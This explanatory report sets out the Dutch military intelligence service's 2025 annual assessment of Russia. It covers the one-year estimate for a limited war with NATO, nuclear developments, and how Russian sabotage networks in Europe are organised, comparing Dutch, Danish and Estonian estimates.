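# The Dutch military intelligence report for 2025 and its assessment of Russian threats to the Netherlands and Europe

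## The report, the service that wrote it and its verdict on Russia

The Dutch Military Intelligence and Security Service (Militaire Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst, or MIVD) is part of the Ministry of Defence and separate from the country's civilian intelligence service. On 21 April 2026 the MIVD, under its director Vice-Admiral Peter Reesink, released its public annual report for 2025, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The report is 48 pages long and in Dutch, so every English quotation from it is a translation. It came out in the fifth year of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, and its main judgement is that Russia poses the largest and most direct threat to peace and stability in Europe.

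The report's formal audience is parliament, and Defence Minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) sent it to the lower house the same day with a two-sentence letter, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*. The wider public heard of it through the press. Reesink told journalists in The Hague that Europe "needs to stand on its own two feet" in intelligence as well as in defence, Anthony Deutsch reported for Reuters. Reesink named the war in Ukraine as the greatest security threat to the Netherlands and pointed to the military cooperation between Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

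### Two services and a duty to publish

The civilian service is the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (Algemene Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst, AIVD), which answers to the interior minister. Both services work under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. The Eerste Kamer's *Regels met betrekking tot de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2017), the bill that reached the upper house in February of that year, sets out each service's tasks. The AIVD investigates people and organisations whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the democratic order, the security of the state or its other important interests. The MIVD studies the strength and armed forces of other countries so that the Netherlands can build up and use its own forces effectively. It also investigates threats to the safety or readiness of those forces. Both services may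 research foreign countries, but the MIVD may do so only on matters of military relevance.

Russia falls on both sides of that line, and the MIVD made several of its findings about Russia jointly with the AIVD. Neither service may investigate crimes. When someone needs arresting, a service sends what it knows to the police or the public prosecutor in an *ambtsbericht*, an official notice to an authority that can act on the findings.

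The act obliges the responsible ministers to send both houses of parliament a public report before 1 May each year. The report must give a full overview of the subjects each service worked on in the past year and those it will in any case work on in the current one. In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Interior Minister Heerma (2026), who sent parliament the AIVD's report two days after the MIVD's, described the purpose as public accountability. According to the AIVD's *The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017*, the rules on openness follow from the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the work of such services to be "clear, foreseeable and accessible" to the public.

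The same article of the act bars the report from revealing the means a service used in a particular case, its secret sources, or how much it currently knows. Readers therefore get the MIVD's conclusions with hardly any of the evidence behind them. Ministers can give parliament the rest in confidence, and a committee of the lower house, the Commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten, oversees the secret aspects of both services. For example, this committee receives the MIVD's full plan for 2026, which is a state secret, while parliament as a whole receives an outline, according to a cover note to the MIVD's *Jaarplanbrief 2026*.

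### Just under six pages on Russia

The first and longest chapter covers the intelligence work, by country and then by theme: Russia, China, the Middle East, the Caribbean, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, extremism in the armed forces, support for missions abroad, and protective tasks such as screening staff. Three shorter chapters cover legal accountability, the organisation and its new building, and the year's figures. The figures include the 4,916 taps the MIVD placed in 2025, with each tapped device counted separately.

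The part on Russia runs from page 7 to partway down page 13. Without the photograph that fills page 11, it has just under six pages of text, about an eighth of the whole report, or a sixth if the covers, photographs and blank pages are excluded. Around half of this text covers the war in Ukraine, nuclear weapons, the growth of the Russian army and Russia's dependence on Chinese satellites. Roughly two and a half pages cover sabotage, espionage and cyberattacks against European countries, and the warning about AI in Russian cyberattacks is two sentences long. Other parts of the report mention Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, its attempts to obtain strategic goods in the Netherlands, and its military presence in Africa.

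Page counts are a poor guide to how hard the MIVD works on Russia. In written answers of 29 June 2026, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the defence minister explained that ministers set the priorities of both services in a four-year directive and that the MIVD cannot publicly disclose what it investigates. The page counts do show how compressed the public assessment is, with some of its most serious claims made in a single sentence.

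### The verdict and the aims behind it

The verdict appears twice, in Reesink's foreword and at the top of the Russia chapter, in nearly the same words. It rests on the MIVD's view that the war in Ukraine is one part of a long Russian effort to change the international legal order and the European security architecture (the alliances, treaties and understandings that keep order on the continent). In the MIVD's reading, Russia seeks a multipolar world, one with several centres of power, in which it is one of the great powers.

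*Tussen vrede en oorlog* ("Between peace and war"), which the AIVD and MIVD published together two months earlier, in February 2026, explains what such a change would mean in practice. It says Russia wants to discuss Europe's security with the United States alone and to weaken the NATO presence that has moved towards Russia's borders since 1997, when NATO promised not to station substantial forces in new member countries. It also says Moscow rules out Ukrainian membership of NATO, even in the distant future.

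To achieve this, Russia uses means that stop just short of open military conflict. The foreword lists cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, sabotage and espionage. According to the MIVD, Russia uses them to cause fear and unrest and to sway decisions in national capitals and international bodies. The service says they are also meant to create conditions that favour Russia, both for putting pressure on other states and for starting military operations.

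The Dutch documents differ in emphasis. The February publication describes such activity as a possible alternative to armed conflict. The *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* (2025), a Dutch assessment of threats from foreign states, likewise describes sabotage as a way for Russia to pursue its aims without ending up in a war with NATO. The MIVD says it can also be groundwork for such a war. The two readings are compatible, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which applies, because mapping a seabed cable or gaining a foothold in a network is useful in either case.

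The MIVD sees a real risk of unintended escalation. During the Cold War, two clear blocs, working arms control, a shared understanding of deterrence and regular channels for talks reduced such risks. The service finds these largely absent now, and it thinks the unpredictable course of American security policy may affect how Russia weighs what it could gain or lose. It considers a conventional war between Russia and NATO almost ruled out while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, but estimates that, in the circumstances most favourable to Moscow, Russia could be ready for a regional conflict within a year of the fighting's end.

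### Why the Kremlin treats the war as existential

The MIVD gives two reasons for thinking that the Kremlin sees the war in Ukraine as existential, meaning that it believes its own survival, or Russia's, depends on the outcome. First, the regime believes it is fighting for more than territory, including Russia's position in the world and the future of the Russian nation, its culture and its traditional values (which the MIVD says Russia has "appropriated"). Second, the Russian leadership considers security inside and outside the country inseparable, and regards liberal democracy as a danger to internal stability and to its own grip on power.

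The AIVD and MIVD go further in their joint publication, describing a conflict between Russia and the West on three levels. The Kremlin expects only the military conflict to end in negotiations, and it expects the economic one to last longer. It sees the ideological conflict as the most fundamental, a clash between a unique Russian civilisation and a decadent, expansionist West in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. European governments are rearming to prepare for a possible Russian attack, and the Kremlin takes this as confirmation of their hostile ambitions.

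It is unclear how sincere the Kremlin's belief is. The services warn that a perception is subjective by definition, and they suspect the underlying motive is probably to keep the regime in power. As evidence of conviction, they point to the enormous losses President Putin is willing to accept. Those losses fit a leadership that thinks the nation is at stake, but they equally fit one that fears the consequences of stopping, and the services report that the Kremlin fears unrest at home if Russians come to see a peace deal as a concession. The practical consequence for the Netherlands is much the same either way. If Russia's quarrel is with the Western order, or with the example democracies set, a ceasefire in Ukraine would not settle it. The services therefore expect hostile activity in Europe to continue in waves after a ceasefire.

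### Why the Netherlands is a target

No physical sabotage took place in the Netherlands in 2025, according to the MIVD. The service still considers the country a potential target, mainly because it gives Ukraine considerable aid and is a European hub for transport and information. Russian sabotage mostly targets organisations involved in the war, particularly military and logistical ones, so the Netherlands' role as a hub gives it more potential targets than its size suggests.

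The Netherlands also hosts the International Court of Justice and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), both in The Hague, which the AIVD and MIVD say Russia regards as targets. In her answers of June 2026, the defence minister cites Russia's attempt to hack the OPCW in 2018 as evidence that military cyber threats can reach Dutch soil. The MIVD also says that Russia, China and Iran threaten Dutch industry's strong position in semiconductors, quantum technology and aerospace through espionage or covert takeovers.

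The Netherlands is not Russia's highest priority. For covert influence, Russia prioritizes politically leading countries, such as Germany and France, and countries where it expects a receptive audience. Its sabotage has so far concentrated on the Baltic states, Poland, and prominent backers of Ukraine such as Britain and Germany. The services describe Russian conduct as largely opportunistic, so a single Dutch decision or political statement about the war could make the Netherlands a higher priority.

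### The terms, and how sure the MIVD is

Hybrid activity usually means hostile state action short of open armed conflict, such as sabotage, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The AIVD and MIVD define it slightly more narrowly in their joint publication, which treats classic espionage as a separate activity that supplies information for hybrid activity. The Russia chapter of the annual report does not use the term, but the foreword lists espionage with the other activities. The grey zone, which the services call the "twilight area" (in translation), is the range of hostile conduct between peace and open war.

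Attribution, the finding that a particular state or group was behind an act, can take years. An ammunition depot in the Czech Republic exploded in 2014, but the public did not learn until 2021 that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. When drones were reported near airports and military sites, investigators often could not tell whether there had been a drone at all. Where there was one, they could not find out who was flying it, so they could not establish whether Russia was involved. The services warn that news stories that present suspicions as facts help Russia by making its reach look greater than anyone has shown it to be.

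The MIVD shows how certain it is through its wording. It "establishes" (*stelt vast*) that a Russian group tried to get into chat accounts around the world, which presents this as a finding. It "assesses" (*beoordeelt*) how soon Russia could be ready for a regional conflict and "estimates" (*schat in*) Russian casualties, both of which are judgements from incomplete information. The service expresses less certainty when it writes that Russia is "probably" (*waarschijnlijk*) stationing a new missile in Belarus, or uses "seems" (*lijkt*) for the motive behind an attack on the Dutch police. It calls it "possible" (*mogelijk*) that Russian hackers will direct more of their capacity at NATO countries after the war, but doesn't say how likely this is.

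The report has no key that ties these words to percentages. The 2017 act requires the services to label the data they handle internally with either an indication of reliability or a reference to the source, but the public version includes neither. The report states some of its most important claims as fact, without any marker of likelihood: that Russia is the largest threat, that it is already making concrete preparations for a possible conflict with NATO, and that the war is existential for Russia's rulers. The last of these is an inference about what those rulers think.

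The MIVD's public findings on each Russian instrument come down to the following.

| Instrument | What the MIVD reports |
|---|---|
| Preparation for a limited war | Russia is making concrete preparations for a possible conflict with NATO, with small territorial gains meant to divide the alliance politically. |
| Sabotage | It peaked in Europe in the summer of 2024 and then fell; preparatory activity has risen cautiously since the summer of 2025. |
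| Human espionage | It still plays a leading role, with intelligence officers working under various covers. |
| Acquisition of technology | Russian services help to obtain technology and dual-use goods (goods with civilian and military uses) abroad, partly evading sanctions. |
| Cyber espionage | Russian groups try to break into Dutch, EU and NATO government systems, and got into the chat accounts of several Dutch officials. |
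| Cyber sabotage | Ukraine remains the first priority; some groups are investing in the capacity to carry it out later, and a wider use against NATO and EU countries is possible after the war. |
| Disinformation | The foreword names it among Russia's means; the Russia chapter gives no Dutch case. |

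## Whether Russia could start a limited war with NATO within a year

The MIVD assesses that Russia, "in the circumstances most favourable to it" (in translation), can generate enough combat power to start a regional conflict against NATO within a year of the fighting in Ukraine ending. The service all but rules out a conventional war with NATO while Russia is fighting in Ukraine.

The one-year period has no fixed start date because it begins when the fighting in Ukraine stops, and the war was still going on when Reesink briefed parliament about the estimate on 30 September 2026. The estimate describes what Russia could do if everything went its way, and leaves open whether Russia wants to do it. It also doesn't name a region, though assessments from other countries usually point to the Baltic.

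### How the estimate changed in the retelling

The figure of one year was not new in 2026. Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, warned in March 2025 that Russia could be ready for a large troop movement a year after a truce, according to Defense News' *Russia seen ready for big troop move year after Ukraine truce* (2025). Reesink gave the same period that spring, Militarnyi's *Dutch intelligence* reported. In February 2026 the AIVD and MIVD made it "possibly less than a year", in the least favourable scenario. (What is least favourable for the Netherlands is most favourable for Russia, so this is the same scenario seen from the other side.)

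The estimate of a year has therefore barely changed in eighteen months. If Russia were steadily building up its stockpiles, one might expect the estimate to shrink. Perhaps losses in Ukraine cancel out the gains, or perhaps a year was always a rough estimate.

In the February publication, though not in the annual report, the two services judge it unlikely for now that Russia will carry out a military operation against NATO that is limited in time and territory. They stress that Russia's capacity for such an operation does not mean it intends one, and note that it has less risky ways to weaken the alliance.

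The government repeated the estimate less carefully. Its April 2026 letter on defence policy, published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), says Russia may need less than a year to build up capacity for a military operation against NATO allies, but omits the services' reference to limited geographical aims. The defence ministry's white paper of 29 June did mention limits, but it described a possible attack rather than the capacity for one. As summarised in European Pravda's *Dutch intelligence says Russia could launch limited operation against NATO member* (2026), Russia could, in the worst case, launch a limited operation against a NATO member after the war. Readers who saw only these versions would think the services consider an attack more likely than they do.

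### Why Russia would want so little territory

In the MIVD's scenario, Russia takes a limited amount of territory to split NATO politically, not to defeat it militarily, and threatens to use nuclear weapons if necessary. In their joint publication, the AIVD and MIVD say Russia would also aim to force concessions on how Europe organises its security.

The MIVD does not explain how losing a small area could break up an alliance of 32 countries, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member decides for itself what action is necessary. If Russian troops seized a border town and then stopped, every allied government would have to decide whether to fight to get it back, knowing that Russia might answer a counterattack with nuclear weapons. Some would probably prefer to negotiate. If a large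 ally did so, the other members would have good reason to doubt that anyone would come to their aid, and that doubt would benefit Russia far more than holding the town.

Such a conflict would involve the Netherlands from the start, even if it took place 1,500 kilometres away. Brekelmans said in 2025 that if Putin attacks a neighbouring NATO country, the Netherlands must help defend it.

### An army that grew despite 1.2 million losses

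The MIVD estimates that Russia has suffered about 1.2 million permanent losses since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, counting dead, wounded and missing, or an average of roughly 300,000 a year. More than half a million of the 1.2 million are dead. Ukraine has lost about half a million people by the same count. In 2025 the gap between the two sides' daily death tolls narrowed because Ukrainian losses rose. The service finds this worrying because Ukraine, unlike Russia, can hardly replace its losses.

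According to the MIVD, Russia has replaced its military losses and expanded its army, despite losing 300,000 people a year. In 2025 it recruited and trained personnel, produced heavy weapons and built up strategic ammunition reserves. It is investing on a large scale in weapons that have proved crucial in Ukraine, including ground-based air defence, long-range weapons and, above all, drones and defences against them. The AIVD and MIVD say that supplies from China, Iran and North Korea help Russia set aside a limited part of its own production for the reserves. Defence Minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told parliament in June 2026 that the Russian armed forces have more capacity, in numbers, than they had in 2021.

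If these judgements are right, they help explain why the MIVD thinks Russia could be ready so soon. Most of Russia's new recruits and military production now go to the front. Once the fighting stopped, they would go towards expanding its forces, at least until the Kremlin scaled back recruitment and production. The MIVD itself says that as long as Ukraine's defence holds, it delays the build-up of a threat to NATO territory.

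The MIVD also sees a considerable improvement in the quality of the Russian armed forces, because they build their combat experience, particularly with unmanned systems, into their exercises. Its main example is ZAPAD-2025 (*zapad* is Russian for "west"), an exercise Russia held with Belarus in September 2025. Russia normally holds a large exercise facing west every four years, and this was the first since the full-scale war began. It was smaller than earlier editions, as the MIVD had expected, because the war ties down much of the Russian forces. The MIVD still saw improved command and the use of unmanned systems at every level. It concludes that the Russian armed forces are both larger and more effective than before the war.

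ZAPAD-2025 is weak evidence about a war with NATO. Although a small exercise can show that units know how to use drones and that commanders have learned from Ukraine, it can't show whether Russia could move and supply a large force quickly over long distances. That ability is one of the two things the minister says Russia still lacks.

### Ammunition and mobile warfare

The minister's written answers of 29 June 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's record, give the fullest public explanation of the estimate. Members of the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, had asked how Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO so soon after losing so many people. They also asked how the MIVD had weighed the loss of experienced soldiers, the scope for recruiting new ones, demographic trends and public support for more war.

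The minister replied that Russia still has large reserves of people and equipment, but she named two conditions that it does not yet meet. It needs more ammunition, and it is raising production to build up its stocks at an increasing pace. It also needs different training, because its army has trained for a static war in Ukraine rather than a highly mobile war in Eastern Europe. The MIVD assesses that Russia can meet both conditions within a year after large-scale combat operations end.

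The claim about ammunition is easy to believe, because shells that Russia now fires in Ukraine would go into storage from the first day of a ceasefire. Training is more doubtful, since the MIVD itself says Russia gains ground in Ukraine only in small steps, so few of its soldiers can have much practice in fast advances. Russia would also have to withdraw units from a long front, bring them back to strength and retrain them, and twelve months is a short time for that. It may be enough for the modest force that a small land grab requires, but the minister did not say how large a force or how much ammunition the MIVD has in mind.

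Her answers, which were meant to clarify the estimate, are also inconsistent about the timing. In one paragraph she writes that Russia can build up enough strength for a geographically limited war "in at least a year" (*in tenminste een jaar*), and in the next that it can do so "within a year" (*binnen een jaar*). Taken literally, the two agree only if Russia needs exactly a year. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, since the annual report and Reesink's later briefing both give less than a year.

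The minister said Moscow could be ready for a large-scale armed conflict with NATO before 2030 "in the current situation". She added that such a war is almost out of the question while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, because that war takes up too much of its military power. The 2030 date therefore seems to assume that the fighting ends well before then, although she did not say so.

The minister was more reassuring about Russia's intentions than the annual report. She said the Netherlands currently sees no concrete Russian intention to enter a military conflict with NATO, and expects Russia to avoid one for the time being and keep operating in the grey zone. She still called a conflict a real possibility as Russian strength grows, with consequences serious enough to prepare for. She concluded that military aid to Ukraine is also an investment in Dutch security, because Ukraine is keeping a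 Russian threat away from NATO while it fights its own war.

That conclusion follows if the estimate is sound. But by the same reasoning, the ceasefire that European governments say they want would start the estimated one-year period.

The PVV members had also asked what assumptions lay behind the analysis, why a year was realistic and what the "favourable circumstances" were. The minister declined to disclose the assumptions, saying that more detail about the sources and information would harm national security. On the other two questions, she referred them to her earlier answer, in which she explained the year but did not define the circumstances.

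### What Reesink added in September

Reesink explained what "the most favourable circumstances" meant three months later, in his briefing to the lower house. He said they mainly mean that Russia's military industry keeps running as it does now and that the Russians are still willing to fight, as the news agency ANP reported in Nieuws.nl's *MIVD ziet geen intentie bij Rusland voor snel conflict met NAVO* (2026). He added that something like war-weariness was emerging in Russia.

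He put the period at slightly less than a year for a small-scale conflict. He also said that the MIVD saw "no intention" (in translation) on Russia's part to start a conflict with NATO soon after the war. He thought the most likely outcome was that the present phase between war and peace would continue for a while. He described military escalation, in English, as the "most dangerous" scenario.

Armed forces commonly prepare for both an opponent's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one, even when they think the most dangerous one is improbable. The one-year estimate concerns the most dangerous case. It helps a defence ministry plan for how little time it might have, but it isn't a forecast.

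Neither of Reesink's two conditions is certain to hold after a peace. The AIVD and MIVD say a ceasefire would cause problems for the Kremlin. Large numbers of soldiers would come home, some of them wounded and traumatised, along with convicts who had won their freedom by fighting. Contract soldiers and arms workers would earn less. High arms production would not make anyone more willing to fight, but it would soften the fall in incomes, so the Kremlin would have a domestic as well as a military reason to maintain it.

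### Other countries' estimates

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service published the most detailed timeline in February 2025. European Pravda's *Denmark's intelligence* (2025) set out its three steps. If the fighting in Ukraine stopped, Russia could probably wage a local war against one neighbouring country after about six months. After about two years, it could pose a real threat to one or more NATO countries and be ready for a regional war around the Baltic Sea. After about five years, it could be ready for a large-scale war in Europe. The last step assumes that NATO does not match Russia's build-up, according to the Kyiv Post, and that the United States stays out, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia may find opportunity to launch large-scale war on Europe*.

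| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service | February 2025 | Local war with one neighbour after about six months, regional war in the Baltic Sea area after about two years, large-scale war after about five |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | February 2026 | No attack on a NATO country expected in the coming year |
| MIVD | April 2026 | Capacity for a regional conflict with NATO within a year after the fighting ends, in the circumstances most favourable to Russia |
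| Dutch defence minister | June 2026 | Readiness for a large-scale conflict with NATO before 2030 |

The Dutch and Danish dates for a large war match. For the smaller war, the Danish estimate of how long Russia would need before it could credibly threaten NATO is about twice the Dutch one. Part of the gap may exist because the two services assess different scenarios. A regional war against several countries around the Baltic needs far more troops than seizing a small piece of land, and the MIVD assumes that circumstances favour Russia throughout. The MIVD's scenario lies somewhere between the first and second Danish steps. The Danish figures are also more than a year older.

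The Estonian and Dutch assessments can both be right, although Estonia's appears to disagree most sharply with the Dutch one. Estonia borders Russia and would be an obvious target, yet its Foreign Intelligence Service does not expect Russia to attack any NATO member in the coming year. Defense News' *Russia could be ready for NATO conflict year after Ukraine, Dutch warn* (2026) reported that the service thinks its next annual assessment will probably be similar, because Europe is strengthening its deterrence. The Estonians are predicting what Russia will do, while the Dutch figure concerns what Russia could do after a ceasefire, which has not yet happened. The Dutch services also consider an attack unlikely for now.

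The Danish Defence Intelligence Service likewise saw no present threat of a regular military attack on Denmark in its *Intelligence Outlook 2025*, published in December 2025. It expected the war in Ukraine to tie up Russian resources through 2026. Its worst case for the next few years included Russia being ready for a regional war in the Baltic and China being ready for one over Taiwan.

Some officials and analysts are more alarmed. In 2025 Andrius Kubilius, the European commissioner for defence, cited Danish and German intelligence to suggest that Russia might test Article 5 by 2030, according to Euromaidan Press' *One year is all Putin needs*. In the summer of 2026 the Dutch security analyst Rob de Wijk wrote in *The Ministry of Defence's memorandum is particularly vague* that the Polish and Latvian intelligence services had just reported Russian preparations for limited incursions into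 the Baltic states to test NATO's resolve. He finds it logical that Putin might decide to test the alliance when the American president keeps casting doubt on it.

De Wijk's argument points to a weakness in the reassurance about Russia's intentions, which can change quickly and secretly. Building up ammunition stocks takes months and leaves traces that satellites and informants can pick up, but a leader can change his mind in an afternoon without anyone outside the room knowing. That Russia had no intention of attacking in September 2026 does not show that it will have none later.

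### Money, people and the case for a slower recovery

The economy is the best-documented reason to doubt that Russia can rebuild quickly. The MIVD does not know whether Russia can afford its expansion plans in the long run, and says that continuing losses could frustrate them. The federal budget and the arms industry depend heavily on oil and gas income, and during 2025 Ukrainian attacks on refineries, pipelines and tankers increasingly strained domestic fuel supply and exports. The minister called Russia's economic situation unfavourable and said it was unclear how long the country could sustain the war, although she thought Russian society could endure more hardship than people in the West sometimes assume.

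These problems weaken the 2030 estimate more than the one-year estimate, because years of rearmament require sustained funding. A small operation within months of a ceasefire would mostly use troops, weapons and factories that Russia already has, and the ceasefire would presumably end Ukrainian attacks on Russia's oil industry.

The argument from losses and demography is harder to settle because the minister barely addressed it. She thinks Russia's large reserves and the experience its forces have gained outweigh the wear and tear. She said nothing about demographic trends, although the PVV members had asked about them. Russia has lost the experience of half a million dead soldiers, and their replacements need training in the kind of warfare that the minister says Russia is not yet ready for. A limited attack would need only a fraction of the army, so Russia could concentrate its best units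 on it. But that would leave fewer good troops to hold the gains if NATO fought back, and the political plan depends on holding them.

### New nuclear weapons and less warning

Russia has the world's largest arsenal of strategic and tactical nuclear weapons to back the nuclear threat in the MIVD's scenario. In October 2025 it tested two new nuclear-powered weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. The MIVD expects both to carry nuclear warheads in the future.

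Ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres are a third type of weapon, and they matter more for a limited war in Europe. A treaty between Washington and Moscow banned them until 2019, and Russia has ended its pause in deploying them. It has probably stationed one type, the Oreshnik, in Belarus. The MIVD considers such missiles extremely destabilising in a crisis, partly because they give so little warning. Leaders who have only minutes to identify an incoming missile are more likely to assume the worst.

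Russia revised its public nuclear doctrine in 2024. The AIVD and MIVD say that this lowered the threshold for nuclear use in practice, and that Moscow did it to strengthen nuclear deterrence without losing credibility or freedom of action. A lower declared threshold suits the strategy of seizing a little land and daring NATO to take it back. It doesn't show that Russia would carry out a nuclear threat, but the strategy requires only that some allied governments believe it might.

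The MIVD says a new nuclear arms race is beginning and expects it to be harder to restrain than the Cold War one. It cites the lack of working arms control and China's possible rise as a third nuclear superpower. It also says AI and quantum computing could affect how states make nuclear decisions, but does not explain how.

### Escalation that nobody intends

A war could also begin without anyone deciding to start one. The AIVD and MIVD believe that Russia does not fully control the effects of its hybrid activity. Russia also tests how far the West is willing to escalate. When it attacks Ukraine from the air, it operates at the edges of NATO airspace and accepts the risk of border incidents that injure or kill people.

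The Danish service expects Russia to take more risks of this sort. It describes an increasingly threatening Russian military posture around Denmark. It also thinks that doubt about America's role as the guarantor of European security will make Russia more willing to step up its hybrid attacks on NATO.

The conditions attached to the one-year estimate do not apply to an accident. A Russian missile could come down in a Polish village before Russia has refilled its ammunition stores, retrained its brigades or reached a ceasefire in Ukraine. The MIVD judges that a conventional war with NATO is almost ruled out while the fighting lasts because so much of Russia's army is tied down in Ukraine, but that offers less protection against an accident than against a planned attack.

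## How Russian sabotage in Europe is organised

Russia already carries out sabotage in Europe. The AIVD and MIVD say Russia became more willing to take risks during 2024 and now accepts that its sabotage may injure or kill people. They think revenge may play a part, because the Kremlin blames the West for Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia. In some cases Russia planned to kill from the start. Its best-known target was the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms maker that supplies Ukraine, but the plot failed.

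### From embassy officers to hired hands

Many Russian intelligence officers in Europe used to pose as embassy diplomats, which gave them a reason to live in the country and immunity from prosecution. From 2022, many European countries expelled these officers. The MIVD says the expulsions and stricter visa rules in the Schengen area, where travellers cross most borders without passport checks, have made it harder for the Russian services to operate. Without a diplomatic post or a visa, an officer cannot easily meet an agent, hand over cash or inspect a target.

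The Russian services responded by getting other people to do the work. The MIVD describes layered networks of coordinators, facilitators and low-level agents. The low-level agents carry out the sabotage, both physical and digital. The MIVD does not explain what the other two groups do, but judging by their names and known cases, coordinators pass on orders and track the work, while facilitators arrange what a job needs, such as money, materials or transport. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says the money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while police and courts in different countries cooperate slowly.

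According to the AIVD and MIVD, low-level agents are offered tasks through a messaging app such as Telegram or through a personal contact. The tasks can include gathering information, spreading disinformation, taking part in a cyberattack, and scouting or attacking a target. Often the agents are paid only after they prove, usually with a video, that they did the job. Most seem to want quick and easy money. They rarely show sympathy for Russia, and many don't seem to know that they are working for it. Some are minors, and several had criminal records.

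Besides recruiting online, the Russian services recruit at the border and inside Russia, particularly among people who need to travel there, says Taavi Narits, deputy head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Officers who recruit this way do not need visas because they never have to leave Russia.

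Each extra intermediary makes it harder to trace an order back to Moscow. Police who arrest an arsonist may find a Telegram account, a video and a payment, but the person behind the account may be another hired intermediary. An arsonist who never knew who the client was can't identify them to the police.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, described a similar structure in November 2026. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, the IISS thinks the Kremlin sets the priorities and leaves the intelligence services to run the operations. The IISS sorts the people involved by skill. Unskilled recruits, often criminals or vulnerable people found online, form by far the largest group. A growing number of semi-skilled agents can use more complex methods, such as home-made bombs. Russian intelligence officers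 still carry out the most demanding operations themselves, against the most important targets.

### What Russia gives up by using amateurs

Hired amateurs are easy to replace but bad at keeping secrets. According to the AIVD and MIVD, low-level agents get little or no training, and many lack motivation. Both problems make operations more likely to fail or be discovered by the authorities.

The MIVD considers online recruitment successful for the Russian services but doubts that it will replace the older methods, which are proven and harder to discover. That doubt makes sense, because losing a source inside a defence ministry would hurt a service far more than losing an arsonist it found on Telegram. A service would also hardly trust a teenager looking for quick money to handle such a source. The MIVD concludes that Western services must pay attention to sabotage without neglecting the other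 Russian threats.

The gap in skill may be narrowing. The semi-skilled agents now use explosives with timers and remote detonators, according to UNN's *Russian sabotage incidents in Europe increased by 16% over the year*. If more of them learn to do this, Russia could carry out attacks that are harder to stop and easy to deny.

### From a Telegram message to a prison sentence

A case from Wrocław, in south-western Poland, shows the lower end of such a chain. The AIVD and MIVD summarise the Polish prosecutor's account, according to which a Ukrainian man was recruited through Telegram and paid to set fire to a paint factory there. In February 2025 a Polish court sentenced him to eight years in prison for arson and sabotage at Russia's instigation.

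The case follows the pattern that the services describe, in which someone is approached through a messaging app, given a specific task and paid. A paint factory is not an obvious military target, but paint is flammable, and a large factory fire frightens people whoever caused it. The Dutch account names nobody above the man who went to prison, so the verdict seems to have removed the person in the chain who was easiest to replace.

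Investigators can sometimes trace sabotage beyond the people who carried it out. In July 2025 a British court convicted three men who had set fire to a Ukraine-linked warehouse in London. According to Trend's *Sabotáže z Ruska prudko vzrástli po celej Európe*, the British authorities say the men acted on the orders of Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. This connects the attack to a mercenary group, but not directly to an intelligence service.

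Larger operations need more people, but each of them can know very little. In the summer of 2024 several people posted parcels to addresses in Europe and North America. At least one of them sent test parcels from the Netherlands. The AIVD and MIVD found that this sender had been recruited online and very probably did not know what the parcels were for or that Russia was behind the operation. They think the aim was to map delivery routes and timing, and that the Netherlands was probably not the target. Other parcels contained incendiary devices, and those sent from Lithuania caught fire at DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain.

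The AIVD and MIVD consider it established that Russian intelligence services were involved, and rank the operation among the most advanced and risky so far. Current and former CIA officials told The Washington Post that the fires may have been a trial run for attacks on cargo flights to the United States and Canada. According to The Moscow Times, Lithuania and Poland later charged at least 20 people with terrorism-related offences. In October 2025, Poland and Romania said they had stopped a similar plot that used a Ukrainian courier company.

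### A peak, a decline and a cautious rise

The MIVD does not know why Russia scaled back its sabotage after the peak in the summer of 2024. It takes the cautious rise in preparations since the summer of 2025 as a sign that Russia is keeping open the option of escalating or de-escalating.

That reading assumes Russia chose to slow down. Arrests may also have broken up its networks, or it may have struggled to find reliable recruits. According to Trend, IISS analysts suggested in 2025 that the Russian services might be using a lull to reorganise their networks and improve their tactics.

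The two Dutch publications also differ on what has risen. In February 2026 the AIVD and MIVD wrote of a cautious rise in "sabotage activities" (in translation). Two months later, in a nearly identical passage, the MIVD wrote of activities "in preparation for sabotage". The later wording claims less, because it could mean that the services saw more scouting and planning but not more attacks. The MIVD does not explain the change.

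### What the outside counts measure

Several institutes' separate counts show that sabotage rose steeply up to 2024. bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026) summarises the first IISS study, which came out in August 2025. *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reports a slightly smaller rise. Leiden University (2025) also found a sharp increase from 2022, with a peak in 2024. It published this finding in January 2025, so its count could not cover later years or show whether sabotage then declined.

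The numbers differ widely because the institutes count different things. The Moscow Times gives three of the totals, one each from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, the German security agencies and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IISS, August 2025 | Sabotage, cyberattacks, GPS jamming and attempted murder, without cases that lack direct evidence of Russian involvement | Almost four times as many in 2024 as in 2023 |
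| CSIS | Russian attacks on European and American targets in Europe | Almost three times as many in 2024 as in 2023 |
| ICCT, February 2026 | Operations, planned or carried out, that it can confidently attribute to Russia | 151 since February 2022 |
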